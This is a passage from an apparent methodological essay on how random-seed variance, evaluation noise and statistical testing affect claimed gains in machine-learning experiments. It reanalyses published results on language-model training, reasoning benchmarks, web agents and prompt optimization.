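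At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, 30 comparisons produce about half a false alarm on average, so the uncorrected rule was fairly safe here. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction removed only one result that had passed the rule, a gain of 0.091 with an SD of 0.042 for the team's own model. That gain equals only 1.94 sample SDs, so it would also have failed the rule if the team had used the sample SD, and the rule would then have picked the same five results as the correction. This match is partly luck, because the correction's threshold depends on the other p-values and the rule's does not. The team describes its threshold as "a heuristic and not a corrected test".

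Its conclusion that most fine-tuning gains are within seed noise is less secure. A true gain as large as one SD of the seed-by-seed differences would pass the threshold only about one time in five. If pretraining had no effect, about 15 of the 30 averages would be positive. Assuming independent comparisons, the chance of 23 or more would be only about 0.3%. Some of the 18 gains that missed the threshold are therefore probably real.

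Single seeds were much less reliable than five. The LaBraM model lost 0.060 on one benchmark with one seed but gained 0.059 on average over five. The one clear loss, −0.290 for a model called LUNA, appeared again in new five-seed runs, at −0.272 with the original settings and between −0.124 and −0.287 with three other learning rates.

### What the seed changes

Verdicts can also depend on which random choices the repeated runs vary. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas compared a small GPT-2-style language model with eight versions that each made one change. Thomas had trained each of the nine models once. The baseline had a loss of 3.692 on test text, where lower is better, and six of the changes appeared to improve on it.

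To measure the noise, Thomas trained seven more copies of the baseline, at over $50 each. The first used the original seed and reproduced the original model bit for bit, which showed that the program was deterministic but gave no information about noise. Two copies with new seeds scored 3.673 and 3.654, which together with the baseline gave a 2 SD band from 3.642 to 3.704.

Thomas then separated two sources of randomness. Two copies of the baseline kept its initial weights and changed only the randomness during training, and two more changed the initial weights instead. Most of the changes being tested don't alter the initial weights, so the copies that share those weights are the better comparison for them. The table compares the six apparent improvements with Thomas's band and with two 95% bands that use the sample SD and Student's t multiplier for three runs.

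| Change | Loss | Thomas's 2 SD band, 3.642 to 3.704 | 95% band, all randomness, 3.579 to 3.767 | 95% band, same initial weights, 3.654 to 3.715 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision arithmetic | 3.679 | inside | inside | inside |
| Gradient clipping (limits the size of updates) | 3.678 | inside | inside | inside |
| Extra bias terms in the attention layers | 3.669 | inside | inside | does not apply |
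| Lower weight decay (a pull of weights toward zero) | 3.643 | inside | inside | outside |
| No dropout (random switching-off of units) | 3.641 | outside | inside | outside |
| New learning-rate schedule | 3.602 | outside | inside | outside |

The dropout result fell outside Thomas's band by 0.0006. Thomas notes in a footnote that the band uses the population SD, and that the sample SD would be about 22% larger but would not change the final conclusion. At 2 SD, though, the larger SD widens the band enough to include the dropout result, which changes one verdict.

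Thomas concluded that weight decay, dropout and the learning rate had real effects, and that gradient clipping and the bias terms might not. The same-weights band supports this for the five changes it covers, though only for one set of initial weights. The published losses also show an arithmetic error in the posted variances. Thomas averaged the squared deviations for the first group of three runs but summed them for the other two groups. The correct sample SDs are 0.0190 when everything varies, 0.0061 when only the training randomness varies and 0.0085 when only the initial weights vary.

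Thomas concluded from these groups that the initial weights cause most of the noise. Three runs per group are too few to show that, because two equally noisy groups can easily have SDs this far apart. The baseline was also the worst of the seven distinct unmodified models. Their average loss was 3.674, which is lower than the loss of the model with gradient clipping.

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j*, combined the promising changes: clipping, no dropout, lower weight decay and the new schedule. Together they gave a loss of 3.578. Adding the bias terms raised the loss to 3.604, and restoring the old weight decay instead raised it to 3.590. Thomas concluded that the bias terms hurt in combination and the lower weight decay helped.

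Both verdicts again come from comparing a single run with another single run. The gap between two runs that share initial weights has an SD of about 0.009, so the weight-decay gap of 0.0125 is only 1.4 SD. The bias terms change the initial weights, so the larger SD for runs with different initial weights applies, and their gap of 0.027 is about 1 SD. The total improvement of 0.114 over the baseline is about 13 times the smaller SD, so it is far more secure.

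In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites, aiming to correct specific mistakes. They used three independently collected batches of training data and eight seeds per batch. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance on any of three tasks, while the choice of batch explained 48% on the hardest task. When they drew subsets from one batch instead of collecting new ones, the SD fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and the runs that failed almost completely disappeared. Running five seeds on one fixed dataset would have understated the variation in a similar way.

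### Reinforcement-learning gains under matched evaluation

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested improvements published by other groups. They first ran nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each on three math tests. On AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40, a single model's score varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. They call this figure a standard deviation, but the standard deviations in their results table are mostly 3 to 6 points on these tests, so the larger figure is probably the gap between the best and worst run.

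One team evaluated many published models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds on the small contests and three on larger tests. One group of models had been trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill, with further reinforcement learning. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Under matched conditions, the three OpenRS models gained 0.2, 2.6 and 1.0 points on AIME'24. The team also reported no significant improvement for two other models, Still-3 and the larger Light-R1.

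Welch's test can check these verdicts using the published means and SDs. The table covers four of the models on AIME'24 and AIME'25. The means version of the rule requires a gain of 9.6 points on AIME'24 and 10.4 on AIME'25.

| Model | Gain on AIME'24 | Welch p-value | Gain on AIME'25 | Welch p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Still-3 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
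| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 0.002 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 0.005 | 8.0 | 0.002 |

The means version of the rule rejects all eight gains, including those of DeepScaleR, the only model in this group whose improvement Hochlehnert and colleagues call robust. Welch's test accepts five, and three remain after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. After that correction, only DeepScaleR passes on both contests, which agrees with the team's overall judgment.

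Readers could take the stricter reading from the team's opening chart, which shows the gains within the scatter of the starting model's individual runs. Its caption concludes that the methods do not significantly outperform that model. Like the means version, this approach compares averages with the scatter of single runs, so it can hide a real gain.

Other gains were large enough to pass any sensible criterion. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model. Open Reasoner Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from a model without instruction training, beat the instruction-trained version of the same model on five of the six tests. All of these results come from one trained copy of each model, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

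Repeating runs on one setup also doesn't show how much scores vary with the computing cluster or evaluation program. One model's average on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points across five clusters. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a different one. A researcher who compares five new runs with a baseline copied from someone else's paper could mistake such a gap for an improvement, because the SD of the new runs doesn't include these differences.

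### Verdicts that reversed with more seeds

Sahu and Pandey retracted two of their own claims. In an earlier draft, they concluded that training could not fix a certain kind of mistake, because the agent had failed all 14 tests of whether training could teach it to click a particular filter button. Later training runs with five different seeds gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. They had also claimed, based on one seed, that success rose steadily with more training examples, but this pattern did not hold across three seeds.

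If single runs have an SD of 30 points, a true improvement of 7.7 points, which is typical of published gains, would be expected to appear as a loss in 33% to 44% of one-against-one comparisons.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to learn from its own answers. One kept answers that matched the known solution, and the other kept answers that agreed with a majority of the model's attempts. The researchers counted how many math problems the model stopped solving for every problem it newly solved, so a lower ratio is better. With the first seed, the majority method looked better, at 0.55 against 0.70. With two more seeds it was worse, at 1.53 against 0.74 and 1.33 against 0.45. The majority method raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the first seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the other two.

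The same study shows that noise estimates also need repetition. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as newly reachable if the untrained model failed it 128 times and the trained model solved it at least once in 128 attempts. By this test, an untrained copy appeared to reach 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes reduced the count to zero, but across 110 comparisons among eleven evaluations of the same untrained model, the false rate was 5.8%. Estimates of this rate from four evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine for them to settle to within 2 percentage points.

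The largest replication tested collections of decision trees rather than language models. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (Peng, 2025) compared two ways of drawing the trees' training samples, using 100 seeds where an influential 1996 study had used three. Six of the 57 comparisons reached p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three. According to Peng, three seeds would have suggested the opposite direction for four of those six.

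The table gives the difference between the methods for three common seeds and for all 100.

| Measurement | Seed 1 | Seed 25 | Seed 50 | Average of the three | Average of 100 | p-value with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, prediction error | −0.19 | +0.75 | −0.05 | +0.17 | +0.21 | 0.0005 |
| Waveform, stability | +0.009 | −0.011 | +0.025 | +0.008 | −0.0035 | 0.014 |
| Ringnorm, stability | −0.065 | −0.084 | +0.008 | −0.047 | +0.004 | 0.27 |

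On Boston, which Peng presents as the clearest reversal, two of the three seeds favored the wrong method, but their average of +0.17 already favored the right one and was close to the final figure. The result on Waveform did reverse, and an apparent difference on Ringnorm disappeared.

The Boston effect is about a third of the SD of the seed-by-seed differences. If those differences are roughly normal, the average difference over five seeds would have the wrong sign about 22% of the time. The paired version of the two-SD rule would miss the effect almost every time, however many seeds Peng used.

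### Gains that held up

Some 2026 claims held up when tested again, usually because the gain was many times the noise. Xu and colleagues found that training on answers from a stronger model raised accuracy on AIME problems by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points with three seeds. Sahu and Pandey's agent learned to stop after finishing a task in 97% of test situations, with a standard deviation of 6 points over five seeds.

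*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that a new reinforcement-learning method beat an existing one by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on three shared seeds (paired t-test, p = 0.012). *PolicyLong* (2026), on training models to handle long texts, reports an average gain of 1.67 points over three shared seeds, with p of about 0.004. Both gains are roughly ten times the SD of a single method's runs, so they pass even the overlap version of the rule. The developers of each method ran these checks, and teams whose gains disappear in such a check have less reason to publish it, so the two cases don't show how often training gains replicate.

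The evidence on prompts is mixed. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) repeated an automatic prompt search with three seeds and tested the winning prompts on new topics. The reward rose by between 0.079 and 0.130, and each 95% interval excluded zero. In one search, the gain was 0.202 on the questions used to choose the prompt but 0.079 on new topics.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compares such gains with what luck would produce. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 0.019, but the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain 0.027 on average by luck alone. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best gain was 2.7 times the gain expected from luck, and two prompts were significant after a Holm correction.

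Some single-run gains are about as large as the difference between two evaluations of the same prompt. In one check for *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a prompt search returned its starting prompt unchanged, yet the model solved 4 of 30 AIME problems in one evaluation of that prompt and 3 in the other.

### Errors that replicate

A result can recur in every repetition and still be wrong. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes tests of known defects in an evaluation, such as a scoring program that counts unreadable answers as choice A and so gives the model credit for them whenever A is correct. In 6 of 16 combinations of defect and model, the distortion was large and recurred when the test was repeated. In five of those six, the design of the test guaranteed this. More runs would have made the SD more precise without correcting the mistake.

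Leaking test questions into a prompt search does similar damage. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports another check, in which a search without access to the test questions raised the score on a legal test from 44 to 47 out of 64. When the search used those questions as feedback, the score rose to 61. Rerunning the evaluation on the same 64 questions would show the larger gain each time.

### What this means for reproducibility

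A failed replication is weak evidence against a real but modest improvement. A second team that repeats a five-run experiment has no more power than the first. Using Welch's test, it will miss a true gain of 1 SD nearly three times in four.

Selective reporting makes the first result look stronger than it is. The 0.019 gain on CivilComments was the best of 36, but a reader who sees only the winning prompt and its SD would take it for a small improvement and could not calculate the chance level. Thomas noticed a milder form of this temptation with seed 67, which had given unusually good initial weights. Thomas started the first two combined runs with it, then returned to seed 42 so that the final models would use the same seed as the earlier tests.

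*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they answered repeated requests, then audited the ranking. It concluded that small samples support the order of the variants less than any other part of the results, even though the order is what readers remember.

If a paper doesn't state which version of the rule it uses, readers can apply different versions and reach different verdicts on the same data. For a true improvement of 2 SD, the standard-error and means versions disagree on the same ten scores at least 30% of the time. Papers can also leave out the divisor used to calculate the SD. Sahu and Pandey give no formula for their SDs, but readers can work out from their published scores for each seed that they use the population SD.

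Publishing those individual scores is the easiest remedy. The scores made it possible to correct Thomas's SDs, and they are the only way to see that Sahu and Pandey's average of 53% combines one complete failure, one weak run and three good ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues' table of means and SDs is enough for Welch's test, but it doesn't show whether any runs failed and can't be used for a paired test. Publishing five scores per system requires no further runs, and it lets readers replace the two-SD rule with a better test without repeating the experiment.
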